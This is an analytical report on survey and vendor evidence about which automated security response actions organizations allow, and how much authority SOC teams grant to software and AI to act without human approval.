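# Which automated security response actions organizations enable: survey and vendor evidence

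## Security response actions and the ways they can be switched on

A security response action is a change that a person or program makes to a system, account or message to stop or undo an attack. Examples include deleting a phishing email from the mailboxes it reached and disconnecting an infected laptop from the network. In larger organizations, a team called the security operations center (SOC) monitors systems for attacks and responds to them. Security products have been able to take many response actions without human help for years, but each organization decides which ones to automate. For example, a team may let software delete emails on its own but require a person's approval before it changes anything on the payroll server.

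### From an alert to a contained attack

A SOC works from alerts, the notices that monitoring tools raise when activity looks suspicious. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the steps that should follow. Software filters the recorded events down to an amount that people can read. An analyst then performs triage, checking whether there is a real incident behind the alert and estimating its severity and urgency. The team ranks the incident against others by risk and works out which machines and accounts the intruder has accessed. It then stops the attack from spreading (containment), removes the attacker's files and ways in (eradication), and restores normal service (recovery). NIST suggests that organizations consider letting their tools perform some containment automatically, such as quarantining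 malware or moving a compromised computer to an isolated network. It also recommends that staff keep the ability to choose and perform containment by hand.

Attackers use the time between alert and containment. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), documented one such interval when it investigated Capita, a British outsourcing company. According to the ICO's *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice*, a malicious file landed on an employee's device at 07:52 on 22 March 2023, and a high-priority alert followed at 08:00. By 12:21 the intruder was using a domain administrator account, which gives broad control over a company's Windows network. The security operations centre (SOC) acted on the alert at 18:07 on 24 March, about 58 hours after the break-in. It quarantined the device, ran antivirus software on it and changed the user's password. But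 the intruder still had the administrator account, and at the end of the month copied out nearly a terabyte of data and then released ransomware.

In an incident at QNET, a direct-selling company, by contrast, software isolated a computer 128 seconds after two detections fired, with no analyst involved. It took 102 seconds to correlate the detections and decide to isolate the computer, 14 more to start the isolation, and 12 to finish it. Microsoft published the case to promote automatic isolation in its Defender products, so it is weak evidence about ordinary incidents, but it does show how fast automatic isolation can be.

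### Where EDR, SOAR and MDR fit

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, such as Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, carries out most response actions on computers. It runs on each computer, where it also records activity and raises alerts. Email systems have their own response actions, and so do identity systems, which check passwords and let people sign in. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software connects all these tools by running a playbook, a written sequence of steps, across several of them. For example, a playbook might look up an email's sender, open a ticket, page the analyst on duty and isolate a laptop.

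Kohgadai (2026), in *Automated Remediation in the SOC*, distinguishes the SOAR workflow from the response action at the end of it and notes that a team can run SOAR without ever triggering such an action. Kohgadai does marketing for Prophet Security, which sells an AI analyst, and so has an interest in persuading teams to automate more. The distinction still holds, and it matters for any survey that asks about "automation", because a SOC whose playbooks only open tickets has plenty of automation but no automated response.

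Managed detection and response (MDR) is an outside service whose analysts monitor a customer's systems and may act on them. The customer must decide which actions the analysts may take without asking first. Trend Micro, for example, lets its MDR customers set response actions to automatic or manual approval.

### What each action changes, and what a mistake costs

Email purge removes a message from mailboxes after delivery. Expel, another MDR provider, sends a command to the customer's email service, which searches every mailbox for copies of the message and removes them. Microsoft's *Zero-hour auto purge* describes a similar function in Microsoft's cloud mail. The function covers messages delivered in the past 48 hours and moves them to the junk folder or into quarantine. It does not notify users, so a mistaken purge comes to light when someone misses an expected message. An administrator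 can release quarantined mail, but recipients can at most request the release of messages Microsoft has judged to be malware or high-confidence phishing.

Wrongly removing one message usually does little harm, but a faulty rule repeats the mistake across many mailboxes. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026) records that from 5 to 12 February 2026, an updated rule for spotting bad links quarantined legitimate messages in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026) reported that the fault kept users from sending and receiving email. Microsoft later released the messages. Outright deletion cannot be reversed this way, and Zeltser's *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026) warns that one wrong deletion can lose a legitimate message for good. Product labels do not always show whether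 an action applies to incoming or delivered mail. Trend Micro's "Quarantine Email Message" blocks a sender and quarantines incoming mail, rather than removing a message that has already arrived.

File quarantine moves a suspect file to a place where it cannot run but an administrator can restore it. The user may notice nothing, or may find that a program no longer opens. Quarantining a harmless file causes disruption only if something needs it. For example, quarantining a component of the accounting software can stop work on every machine that has it. MITRE's *Evict*, part of a catalogue of defensive techniques, lists a more severe action called file eviction, which deletes the file.

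Stopping a process ends a running program, and its user may lose unsaved work. The only remedy is to restart the program. This takes seconds on one laptop, as Kohgadai observes, but stopping a process that provides a service to others can cause an outage.

Blocking an address or domain stops computers from exchanging traffic with it. In Trend Micro's service, the analyst adds the item to a block list and can lift the block by removing the entry. People notice a block only if they wanted to reach the address, so most blocks of unknown outside addresses draw no complaints. But Kohgadai gives the example of a supplier's address that the company's payments turn out to go through.

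Ending a session may not cut off access immediately. When somebody signs in, the identity system issues tokens, which are digital passes that programs present in place of the password. Microsoft explains that in its system an access token lasts one hour by default, after which a refresh token obtains the next one. Administrators can revoke the refresh token but not the access token, according to *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. An intruder may therefore keep access until the hour runs out. Some applications also issue their own session passes, which the central system cannot cancel. Microsoft is introducing a faster check, but only for applications that support it. An employee whose session is ended by mistake only has to sign in again. A service account, which software uses to sign in to other software, has no person to do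 that, and Kohgadai warns that revoking its session can halt a production system.

A forced password reset invalidates the old password. The user finds out at the next sign-in and must set a new one, because the reset can't be undone. For on-premises networks, Microsoft recommends two resets in a row to counter attacks that reuse a stored form of the old password. A mistaken reset takes up part of someone's morning and leads to a help desk call. Resetting the password does not necessarily sign out an intruder who is already signed in, and Microsoft lists the reset, revoking tokens and disabling the account as separate steps.

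Account disabling blocks a user or service account from signing in. Trend Micro's version also ends the user's open sessions, while Microsoft requires a separate command for that. The user notices almost immediately and can do almost nothing until an administrator re-enables the account. Disabling a service account by mistake can stop whatever depends on it. Microsoft also has a milder action, "contain user", which blocks the account's traffic to protected computers but leaves the account active, and expires within five days.

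Host isolation cuts a computer off from the network except for its link to the security tool, which analysts use to keep investigating and later release the computer. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, Defender shows a notice to Windows users but not to users of other systems, and an administrator can normally reconnect the machine from the console at any time. Reconnection can fail when a computer is behind certain web proxies, or behind a VPN that carries all its traffic, because it can lose the link to the security tool as well. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* describes the remedy, in which somebody downloads a script made for that device, copies it to the machine and runs it there as an administrator.

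Isolating a laptop by mistake interrupts one person's work for a while, but isolating a server can disrupt everyone who relies on it. If the server runs Microsoft's Hyper-V, which lets one physical machine host many virtual ones, every virtual machine on it also loses its network traffic. CISA's *Isolate Endpoints from Network* (2025) advises responders to establish what a machine does and whose it is before they isolate it. CISA also notes that malicious steps that need no live contact with the attacker may continue inside the isolated machine.

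### Degrees of authority

Suppose a sales manager's account signs in from two continents within an hour. Software that can only recommend actions adds "disable this account" to the alert, and an analyst disables it in the identity system. Software that acts after approval prepares the command and holds it at an approval step, where a proposed action waits until a person accepts it. Software that can act at once, notify and allow undo disables the account, then sends the analyst a message with a button to reverse the change. Software that acts with no review disables the account and records the action in a log that nobody is required to read. In the last two cases the action is autonomous, meaning that no person approves it first.

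Zeltser distinguishes the authority of AI agents in security teams (what they may do) from their autonomy (how independently they may do it), and wants leaders to set the level of autonomy separately for each kind of action. For example, an agent could be free to read every mailbox but need a person's consent to delete anything. His five-level scale, adapted from the one for self-driving cars, runs from a person doing all the work to AI acting alone with audits afterwards. Kohgadai recommends acting first and notifying people immediately for medium-risk actions such as ending a user's session. He also says that a one-click rollback changes how teams feel about an action, even when they almost never use it. Rollback helps only as far as the action is reversible. It can re-enable an account, but it cannot recover unsaved work from a process that the software has killed.

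Actions taken through MDR services can be hard to classify as approved or autonomous. In Expel's phishing procedure, an Expel analyst confirms that the message is malicious and triggers the removal. The customer's settings then determine whether the platform removes the message or passes the job to the customer's own staff. A customer who has chosen removal by the platform will probably call this automatic because none of its own employees approved it, even though an Expel analyst made the decision.

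### Five meanings of "we have automated response"

A security manager who says "we have automated response" may mean only that the product is capable of it. The organization's licence may not include it, because vendors divide capabilities among licences. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint Plan 1, for example, includes only four response actions, all manual. The manager may instead mean that the setting is on, perhaps only for some machines or accounts. The automatic isolation in the QNET case covers workstations, so servers would not be isolated even if a customer turned the feature on everywhere it is available. Finally, the manager may mean that the action has been triggered, as it was at QNET. A setting can be on for years without triggering an action, either because no serious attack occurred or because no detection reached the confidence level the software requires.

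A company can truthfully report in a survey that it uses automated response even while an infected device remains on its network. ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) mentions "some immediate automated action" after the first alert, but the infected device stayed on the network for 58 hours.

### One company, several true answers

A hypothetical freight company runs the same EDR software on its 800 laptops and 60 servers. The company purges malicious email automatically. It lets the software isolate laptops but not servers, and it disables accounts only after an analyst approves. The licence would allow automatic action in all these cases.

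| Question | Truthful answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Have you deployed tools capable of automated response? | Fully | The software runs on every laptop and server |
| Have you automated the removal of malicious email? | Fully | Every purge runs without approval |
| Have you automated the isolation of compromised computers? | Partially | Laptops only |
| Do you use automation to disable accounts? | Partially | Software prepares and executes the change; an analyst approves it |
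| Does software disable accounts without human approval? | No | An analyst approves each one |
| Can your SOC contain an attack on a server with no person involved? | No | Server isolation and account disabling both need a person |

The two questions about accounts concern the same setting but get different answers, because one is about whether software takes part and the other is about whether a person must consent.

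Percentages can also mislead, because they depend on which actions are counted. Suppose that in one year the company automatically purges 3,000 emails and isolates six laptops, while analysts approve the disabling of 12 accounts and isolate two servers by hand. More than 99 percent of its response actions then ran without approval. Excluding the email purges, the share is six in 20, or 30 percent.

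## How much response is automated: the SANS practitioner surveys

The SANS Institute trains security staff and surveys them. Its instructors write the survey reports, which security vendors sponsor. Of its surveys, the Detection and Response Survey comes closest to asking how much response organizations automate. The latest edition dates from December 2025, and SANS has scheduled the next for 9 December 2026, according to SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 Detection and Response Survey Report* (2026).

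### Thirteen percent say "fully"

The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) asked, "Have you integrated automated response mechanisms in your operations?" Thirteen percent of respondents said yes, fully, and 66% said yes, partially. About 15% said not at all, and 6% did not know. In the *SANS 2024 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2024), 16% said fully, 64% partially and 15% not at all, while 5% were unsure.

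The question does not specify a response action or mention approval. The freight company in the previous section, which automates only some of its actions, would answer "partially". So would a company that automates only email purges, or one that automates everything except changes to its payroll server. Two-thirds of respondents answered "partially", which puts them somewhere in that range.

"Fully" is ambiguous too. A team could fully integrate its automated mechanisms, in the sense that they are connected and working, and still have an analyst approve each action. The 2024 survey contains some evidence that people read it this way. It also included the question "How do you currently respond to detected cyber threats?" Only 8.0% chose fully automated systems, half the 16% on the other question, while 67.8% chose semi-automated systems and 22.7% manual intervention. The share was probably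 lower because respondents had to describe their response as a whole. A team whose software handles the routine cases and whose analysts handle the rest would probably call that semi-automated. Lemon's 2025 report has no counterpart to this question, but if SANS had repeated it, the fully automated share might well have been below 13%.

Larger organizations seem to automate more of their response. In 2025, Lemon found full automation most common among large enterprises, at 24% or more, and attributed the 15% with no automated response largely to smaller organizations. The pattern was less clear in 2024, when organizations answering "manual intervention" ranged from firms with fewer than 100 employees to multinationals.

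Most of this automation follows rules written in advance. In 2025, 76% of organizations used predefined playbooks to move from detection to response, 61% used custom scripts, 57% used integration with SOAR tools, and 36% used machine learning models. These figures don't measure how often the software acts on its own, because a playbook can include an approval step or only open a ticket. Much of the work is also still manual. When SANS asked which tools respondents primarily use for response, 89% named EDR and 62% named SOAR, but 51% also said they connect to systems by hand and run commands. In addition, 52% listed lack of automation among their main difficulties in responding to threats.

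SANS also asked how quickly organizations typically respond to a confirmed threat. In 2025, 3% answered within seconds, 40% within minutes and 38% within hours. The "within seconds" figure is a poor count of the organizations whose software acts alone. Automatic isolation at QNET took 128 seconds from the detections, which would fall under "within minutes". The question also covers scoping, or working out how far an intrusion has spread, which people often do even where software contains the threat. This may be why far fewer respondents claim a response within seconds than claim full automation.

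### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The change in full automation from 16% to 13% may not be a real drop, and that needs checking before looking for a cause. Lemon reads it as a likely sign of caution about false positives and disruption to the business.

That depends on how many people answered. Lemon's 2025 report gives no total, but its 51 respondents from banking and finance made up 17% of the sample, which implies about 300 people. The other published counts narrow this to about 293. For 2024, Lemon reports "almost 400" respondents, but the percentages for that year's questions about response fit 348 answers, so some people evidently skipped those questions.

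Suppose that SANS had happened to survey a different 300 people from the same population. The percentages would have come out slightly differently, even with no change in what organizations do. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a share *p* of *n* people, it is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 300 people, the standard error of the 13% is √(0.13 × 0.87 / 300), or 1.94 percentage points, and that of the 16% is 2.12 points. Squaring these two figures, adding them and taking the square root gives the standard error of the change between two separate samples, 2.87 points. The observed fall of 3 points is therefore about one standard error, and chance alone often produces changes of that size. Statisticians usually want a change of about two standard errors before they take it seriously, because chance produces a bigger one only about one time in 20.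 By that standard, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 9 points to a rise of nearly 3.

The share responding within seconds fell from 8% to 3%. Percentages close to zero vary less from sample to sample, so the standard errors are smaller, at 1.57 points for the 8% and 0.98 for the 3%. The 5-point fall is 2.7 times the standard error of the change (1.85 points), which makes it hard to attribute to sampling variation.

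The table below applies the same calculation to other answers, assuming 300 people in each year. Using 348 and 293 instead barely changes the results. If fewer people answered a question, its margin would be wider.

| Answer | 2024 | 2025 | Change in points | Two standard errors, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated response fully integrated | 16% | 13% | −3 | 5.7 |
| Automated response partially integrated | 64% | 66% | +2 | 7.8 |
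| Use predefined playbooks | 74% | 76% | +2 | 7.1 |
| Use integration with SOAR tools | 62% | 57% | −5 | 8.0 |
| Use machine learning models | 35% | 36% | +1 | 7.8 |
| Respond within seconds | 8% | 3% | −5 | 3.7 |
| Expect automation's role to increase significantly | 36% | 47% | +11 | 8.0 |

Only the last two changes exceed two standard errors. Respondents' expectations of automation rose, while their reported use of it stayed about the same. The expectations question covers detection as well as response, so some of the rise may be unrelated to containing attacks.

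A change in SANS's wording could explain the fall in "within seconds" answers, even if teams' speed didn't change. In 2024, SANS defined response time as the time to "start scoping and containment". In 2025, it was the time between initial detection and "scoping/containment", without "start". Someone whose software begins work in seconds but needs ten minutes to finish could reasonably have answered "within seconds" the first time and "within minutes" the second. Lemon instead suggests that incidents have become more complex and that teams must check more before acting, which may also be right.

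All these calculations also assume a random sample, in which every organization of interest had a known chance of being picked, but neither report describes drawing one. If people who answer SANS surveys tend to work at organizations that take security more seriously than most, both years' figures will be too high for organizations in general. A larger sample would not fix this bias, and the standard error, which measures only random sampling variation, does not account for it.

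Changes in who answers the survey can also look like changes in what organizations do. In 2024, only the United States and one other region had more than 24 respondents headquartered there. In 2025, the sample was smaller, but 56 respondents were headquartered in Latin America and 37 in Europe. Large enterprises report full automation more often, so a year with fewer of them in the sample would show a lower overall figure even if no organization had changed its settings.

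The 24% figure for large enterprises is less certain than the overall 13% because it comes from fewer respondents. Lemon does not say how many. If there were 40, the standard error would be 6.8 points, and the range within two standard errors would run from about 10% to 38%, which includes the 13% for the whole sample. Large enterprises plausibly automate more, since they have more alerts and more engineers, but this survey is weak evidence of how much more.

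### AI tools in the SOC

SANS's other recent surveys cover AI more than automated response. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on 444 practitioners, with a separate set of questions for 69 senior security executives. Of the practitioners, 79% use AI or machine learning tools (36% have built them into a defined SOC workflow, and 43% use them outside one). The rest either work where such tools are prohibited or answered that they don't know.

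The 79% and the 36% measure the use of AI, which may not involve any automated response. An analyst who asks a chatbot what a suspicious script does is using AI, and a SOC that has a model summarize every alert before triage has AI in a defined workflow, but neither use isolates a computer. Comparing the 36% with Lemon's 13% therefore doesn't show that AI has nearly tripled the amount of automated response.

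Crowley's published report does not show how many SOCs automate specific containment actions, such as isolating hosts, disabling accounts, purging email or quarantining files, or how many require approval for any of these. Crowley says SANS will release the de-identified responses for others to analyze, which may provide more detail. But only about 150 of the 444 practitioners completed the second part of the survey, which covers technology in depth. With 150 answers, a result of 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a breakdown from that part would support only rough comparisons between actions.

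The previous year's survey, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), gives no results on automated containment. It reports which tasks SOCs perform and which they outsource, and how they organize incident response, hunt for threats, and hire and keep staff. The survey covered 457 security teams, according to Dropzone AI's *Download the 2025 SANS SOC Survey Report* (2025), a vendor's page offering the report.

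Two of the 2025 results relate to automated response, but neither measures it. On remediation, 310 respondents said that their organization handles it in-house, 17 that it outsources the work and 104 that it does both. About 28% of those who answered therefore leave at least some remediation to an outside provider, but either an in-house team or a provider could do the work manually or with software. Crowley also found that, among incident response capabilities, respondents were most satisfied with EDR and with containing adversaries, though some of them may contain adversaries manually.

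The share using AI outside defined operations was 40% in the 2025 survey and 43% in 2026. With samples of this size, a 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

SANS's 2026 AI survey does include automated incident response by name. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, Bromiley (2026) reports that 39% of respondents listed it as a use of AI, the same share as for anomaly detection, compared with 47% for incident investigation. Bromiley, like Kohgadai, works for the AI vendor Prophet Security, though someone else designed the survey. All 536 respondents came from organizations that were using AI or planning to, so the share among all organizations is probably lower.

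The 39% is the share that use AI for this purpose in some way. That could include software that gathers evidence and drafts a containment plan for an analyst to approve. Bromiley does not report how much the AI is allowed to do or which actions these respondents had in mind.

A question about the maturity of AI deployments comes closer to measuring how independently the AI operates. Among respondents using AI, 7% chose "fully autonomous", which SANS defined as AI operating with very little oversight. As 78% of respondents were using AI, this is about 5% of the whole sample, or roughly 29 people. The figure is hard to interpret because the question mixes how much people supervise the AI with how much they depend on it. The other options were experimental, early production, mature production and mission-critical, so someone running an essential system with little oversight could have chosen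 either "mission-critical" or "fully autonomous". An AI that runs with little oversight may also only be sorting alerts rather than responding to them.

SANS also asked respondents in which areas they were confident in AI-generated security decisions without human interaction. Thirty-seven percent selected incident response, compared with 49% for classifying threats and 30% for confirming that a threat is real. It seems odd that more respondents would trust AI to respond to an attack than to confirm one, but perhaps some pictured the AI taking over after an analyst had confirmed the incident. These figures don't measure how many organizations let AI act without approval. A manager may trust the software and still require approval, or may have misgivings but let it act because nobody is on duty at night.

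### Older SANS surveys

The *2019 SANS Automation & Integration Survey* (Filkins, 2019), which surveyed 218 security professionals, found that 59% had little or no automation of their key security and incident response processes (46.3% described the level as low and 12.4% said there was none). Another 33.9% rated it medium and 5.1% rated it high.

Automation has probably spread between Filkins's 2019 survey and Lemon's 2025 survey, in which only 15% had no automated response, but the two surveys don't show by how much. Filkins's overall question covered security processes in general, and respondents rated themselves on a scale from none to high. An organization with one automated response might have answered "low" in 2019 and "partially" in 2025 without having changed anything.

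The 2019 survey also breaks automation down by activity. For security monitoring and detection, 27.1% of respondents reported a high level of automation and 7.9% did the work manually. For incident response, the figures were 10.7% and 27.9%, and for remediation, 7.1% and 35.0%. The percentages are consistent with about 140 answers, which would mean that only about ten people reported highly automated remediation. Even so, the gap between monitoring and remediation is far too wide to be sampling noise. It is also a reason to distrust questions about "security automation" as a whole, because a SOC can automate most of its monitoring and hardly any of its response.

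Filkins defined automation as carrying out a sequence of tasks without human intervention, but respondents understood it in different ways. When SANS asked them to name the key processes they had automated, some described a process, such as removing malicious email after delivery, while others named the alert that triggers one or just the product they use. Respondents probably also meant different things when they ticked "partially".

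An even older figure shows how much wording can affect the results. SANS Institute's *Endpoint Protection and Response* (2018) found that 45% of respondents used "fully automated response processes". Less than a year later, 5.1% of Filkins's respondents reported a high level of automation, and in 2025 Lemon found 13% reporting full automation. Organizations surely did not abandon most of their automation within a year of the 2018 survey. That survey covered endpoints, where EDR and antivirus software have long handled some threats automatically, and its respondents may have counted a blocked or quarantined file as a fully automated response.

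SANS surveys have occasionally asked about particular tasks. The 2024 State of Automation survey, for example, included phishing response among the processes that organizations automate. The *SANS 2019 Incident Response (IR) Survey* (Bromiley, August 2019) asked in more detail how organizations carried out 14 remediation tasks, including isolating infected machines, killing rogue processes and blocking the addresses that attackers use to control malware. For each task, respondents could choose manual, automated or both. Depending on the task, about 6% to 23% chose automated alone. Lemon's 13% falls within that range, but a task counted as automated might still have waited for an analyst to start it.

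This breakdown is based on answers from only about 90 people. The share blocking malicious addresses manually fell from 46% in 2018 to 35% in 2019, which Bromiley welcomed as a gain in efficiency. If the 2018 sample was about as small, the standard error of that change is 7.3 points, so the 11-point drop is only about 1.5 standard errors and could be due to chance. The share removing rogue files by hand rose from 46% to 52% over the same year, which could also be chance.

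## How much authority security teams give AI: vendor-commissioned surveys

SANS does not mention human approval in its questions about automated response. Some security vendors have asked about it more directly, though mostly for AI rather than automation in general. Two vendors asked respondents to place their own SOC on a scale that ends with AI acting by itself. In one survey, 14% said they let AI take some actions without approval, and in the other, 43% did. The vendors offered different answer choices and probably counted different groups of people, which would explain most of the gap.

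### Darktrace: 14% let AI act independently

Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of more than 1,500 chief information security officers (CISOs), IT leaders, administrators and practitioners across various countries and industries. Darktrace sells AI security software, including a product that responds to attacks autonomously. It did not name a fieldwork firm in its 3 February announcement of the report.

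When asked about the "level of AI autonomy in your SOC today", 14% of respondents chose "High: AI can act independently, including taking some remediation actions". Another 70% chose "Medium: AI can take action with human approval", 13% chose "Low: AI only recommends, does not act", 2% chose "None: AI plays no role in decision-making", and 1% were not sure.

Darktrace describes the 14% as those who let AI take remediation actions with no human in the loop. That follows from the survey's wording, but the other respondents don't necessarily require approval for every action. The freight company described earlier lets software purge email and isolate laptops automatically but requires an analyst's approval to disable an account. If the company counts this software as AI, it could correctly answer "High", because the software takes some actions independently, or "Medium", because it takes others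 with approval. A manager who thinks first of the accounts will probably pick "Medium". The 14% therefore probably understates the share of SOCs that let AI take at least one action without approval.

Respondents also had to decide what counts as AI. Microsoft's zero-hour auto purge removes delivered messages without human approval, but probably few of its users think of it as AI acting independently in their SOC. The survey can't show how many organizations use any unattended response actions, because conventional software carries out many of them.

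Many more organizations have AI that could act than let it act. In the same survey, 67% said they use agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Darktrace gave "autonomous security operations" as an example use. The 14% can make up at most about a fifth of agentic AI users (14 ÷ 67). Darktrace suspects that some respondents misidentified the types of AI in their products.

The 70% with human approval covers very different arrangements. An analyst might approve an action within seconds, or leave it for more than two days, as Capita's SOC did with its alert. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance notes that relying on human confirmation can leave gaps in coverage when a team is overwhelmed or unavailable. The survey answer also doesn't specify who must approve the AI's actions. It may be an outside provider's analyst, as in Expel's phishing procedure.

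The 14% and 70% in the Darktrace survey are close to the 13% "fully" and 66% "partially" in Lemon's survey for SANS only by coincidence. "Medium" in the Darktrace survey means that a person approves the action, whereas "partially" in the SANS survey can describe software that acts without approval.

### Prophet Security: 43% run some actions automatically

Kohgadai's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) presents a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. Forty percent of respondents run AI in their SOC, 56% are evaluating or piloting it, and 4% have no plans to adopt it. The firm ViB fielded the survey for Prophet Security, Kohgadai's employer. Prophet Security's *State of AI in Security Operations 2026* (2026) calls the research vendor-neutral and says that ViB conducted it independently. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) says that Prophet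 commissioned it and that the figures are self-reported.

Kohgadai reports that 44% of respondents let AI recommend actions that a human then executes. Another 30% let it execute low-risk actions automatically, and 13% extend this to medium-risk actions. The remaining 13% limit it to read-only triage, in which it examines alerts but changes nothing. No respondent grants full unsupervised autonomy, but 43% (30% plus 13%) let AI take at least some actions without approval.

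Kohgadai doesn't say whether these are percentages of all 250 respondents or only of the 100 who run AI, and the figures fit both. They could represent 44, 30, 13 and 13 of the 100 AI users or, after rounding, 110, 75, 33 and 32 of all 250 respondents. They would also fit the 240 respondents who are running, piloting or evaluating AI, the group behind the 96% "AI use" that Expert Insights reports.

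The surrounding text suggests that these figures cover the 100 AI users. The four answers add up to 100%, and none of them fits a SOC without AI, although 4% of the sample have no plans to use it. The preceding results, on how often the AI's verdicts match an experienced analyst's, are explicitly for AI users. Kohgadai also writes that respondents "allow" AI to act, whereas for another question, which invited hypothetical answers, he writes that they "adopt, or would adopt" it for certain reasons.

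There is some evidence against this reading, since Kohgadai labels several other results as applying to AI users, but not this one. An announcement of the survey in IT-Online (2026) separates findings for all respondents from findings for organizations already using AI, but it omits the autonomy figures. The percentages still most likely describe about 100 people.

The complete absence of full autonomy is less conclusive with so few people. If a share *p* of AI users grant it, the chance that a random sample of *n* users contains none of them is:

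chance of none = (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the true share *p* were 3%, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* = 100 would be 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5%. A result of zero is therefore compatible with a true share of up to roughly 3%. It is less consistent with SANS's 2026 AI survey, in which 7% of AI users called their deployment "fully autonomous". If the true share were 7%, the chance of a zero result would be less than 0.1%. The likelier explanation for the difference is that SANS's definition, AI operating with very little oversight, is looser than "full unsupervised autonomy".

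### Why one survey gives 14% and the other 43%

The table below matches the answers in both surveys to the degrees of authority defined earlier. AI that acts, notifies someone and allows an undo shares a row with AI that acts with no review, because neither survey separates the two.

| What the AI may do | Darktrace | Prophet Security |
|---|---|---|
| Neither recommend nor act | None: 2% | Read-only triage: 13% |
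| Recommend an action | Low: 13% | Recommend, and a human executes: 44% |
| Act after approval | Medium: 70% | No such answer reported |
| Take some actions without approval | High: 14% | Low-risk actions only: 30%; medium-risk actions as well: 13% |
| Take any action without approval | No separate answer | Full unsupervised autonomy: 0% |
| Not sure | 1% | No such answer reported |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the 29-point gap. The standard error is 0.9 points for the 14% (with 1,500 people) and 5.0 points for the 43% (with 100 people), so the gap is nearly six times the standard error of the difference. If all 250 people answered Prophet's question, chance is even less likely to explain it.

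One likely cause of the difference is that the percentages describe different groups. The Darktrace figures cover all respondents. If Prophet's cover only AI users, then the 43 people whose AI acts alone are 17% of the full sample of 250. The remaining difference of about 3 points could easily be due to chance.

But the 17% isn't quite comparable with the 14% either. It is based on the assumption that no organization piloting AI lets it act alone, and some may. Also, 97% of Darktrace's respondents said that AI at least makes recommendations in their SOC, while only 40% of Prophet's run AI at all, so Darktrace's respondents seem to have counted many more products as AI. Perhaps Prophet's respondents were thinking of AI analysts like the one Prophet sells.

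The answer options would also have raised Prophet's figure. Its results include no option for AI that prepares an action and carries it out once a person approves, the arrangement 70% chose in the Darktrace survey. A SOC that works this way would have to choose between "recommend" and "auto-execute low-risk actions", and the second fits better if the SOC also runs a few harmless actions unattended.

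The phrase "low-risk" makes that answer easy to choose. Kohgadai has elsewhere called ending a user's session a medium-risk action, but he defines neither low nor medium risk in his account of the survey. Respondents probably used their own judgment, and most teams that automate an action do so because they consider it low-risk. One team may have been thinking of isolating laptops, and another only of closing duplicate alerts, which isn't a response action. The wording "High: AI can act independently" sounds like it describes the whole SOC, so a cautious team might avoid that answer even though the rest of it mentions only "some" actions.

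Wording alone could account for the gap if about two in five of the teams that chose "Medium" run some low-risk action unattended. That would move 29 of the 70 percentage points at "Medium" and raise Darktrace's 14% to 43%. Such a share is plausible given how many actions security products can take by themselves. The base and the wording could each explain most of the difference, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

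Neither figure applies to any particular action. A SOC in either the 43% or the 14% might let AI block addresses but not act on accounts, or the reverse.

### Trust and comfort

Several other vendors have asked whether people trust AI to act, or are comfortable with it acting, rather than whether they allow it to act. Sapio Research conducted two of these surveys. Its survey for the security company Arctic Wolf covered 1,350 security and IT decision-makers worldwide, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates*. Its survey for Torq, which sells security automation, covered more than 450 CISOs and SOC leaders in four countries, according to Torq's *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report* (2026). Torq's *2026 AI SOC Leadership Report Highlights* (2026) gives more of the figures.

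Cyware, another vendor, polled more than 100 security professionals at RSA Conference 2026 (Knowles, 2026, *Security teams want AI tools under human oversight*). Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners* covers a survey by Exabeam, which also sells security software.

| Sponsor | What respondents said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
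| Arctic Wolf | Trust it with narrowly defined actions, such as blocking malicious IP addresses at a firewall | 53% |
| Exabeam | Trust it to act on its own | 29% |
| Torq | Are comfortable with it acting fully autonomously on incidents of medium severity and below | 72% |
| Torq | Want human approval on everything | 3% |
| Torq | Use it for containment | 37% |
| Cyware | Want it to operate under human oversight | 77% |

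Many respondents to the Torq survey are comfortable with autonomous AI but don't use AI for containment. Even if every team that uses AI for containment is also comfortable with autonomous AI, this group makes up 35% of respondents, or about half of those who are comfortable. Torq says that most of the comfortable leaders haven't deployed autonomous AI, and blames a lack of controls in the platforms they use, a problem Torq claims its own product solves.

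Torq reports that 37% of teams use AI for remediation, though 95% are confident that AI can handle it. The share that lets AI contain attacks unattended is probably well below 37%, since that figure would also include teams whose AI only drafts a plan or waits for approval.

Torq asked about the severity of incidents, not the risk of actions, and the two can differ. A large phishing campaign may be a severe incident, but removing one of its emails is a low-risk action. An odd sign-in on a payroll server may be rated only medium, yet isolating the server could stop everybody's pay. Respondents who accept autonomous AI on medium-severity incidents therefore don't necessarily accept medium-risk actions, which only 13% allow in Kohgadai's figures.

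In the Torq survey, 72% are comfortable with autonomous AI handling incidents of "medium-severity and below", but only 53% in the Arctic Wolf survey trust it to take an action such as blocking an IP address. The gap is surprising because such a block is among the mildest response actions. Sapio conducted both surveys, so a difference between research firms doesn't explain it. Arctic Wolf's sample may have been more skeptical, since it included IT decision-makers as well as security staff, while Torq surveyed CISOs and SOC leaders, 94% of whom use AI in the SOC. Naming an action may also have made respondents think about what could go wrong with it, whereas "medium-severity and below" sounds like routine work. Arctic Wolf also reports a 14% figure, but it is the share who call AI central to their security operations strategy, not the share who let it act alone.

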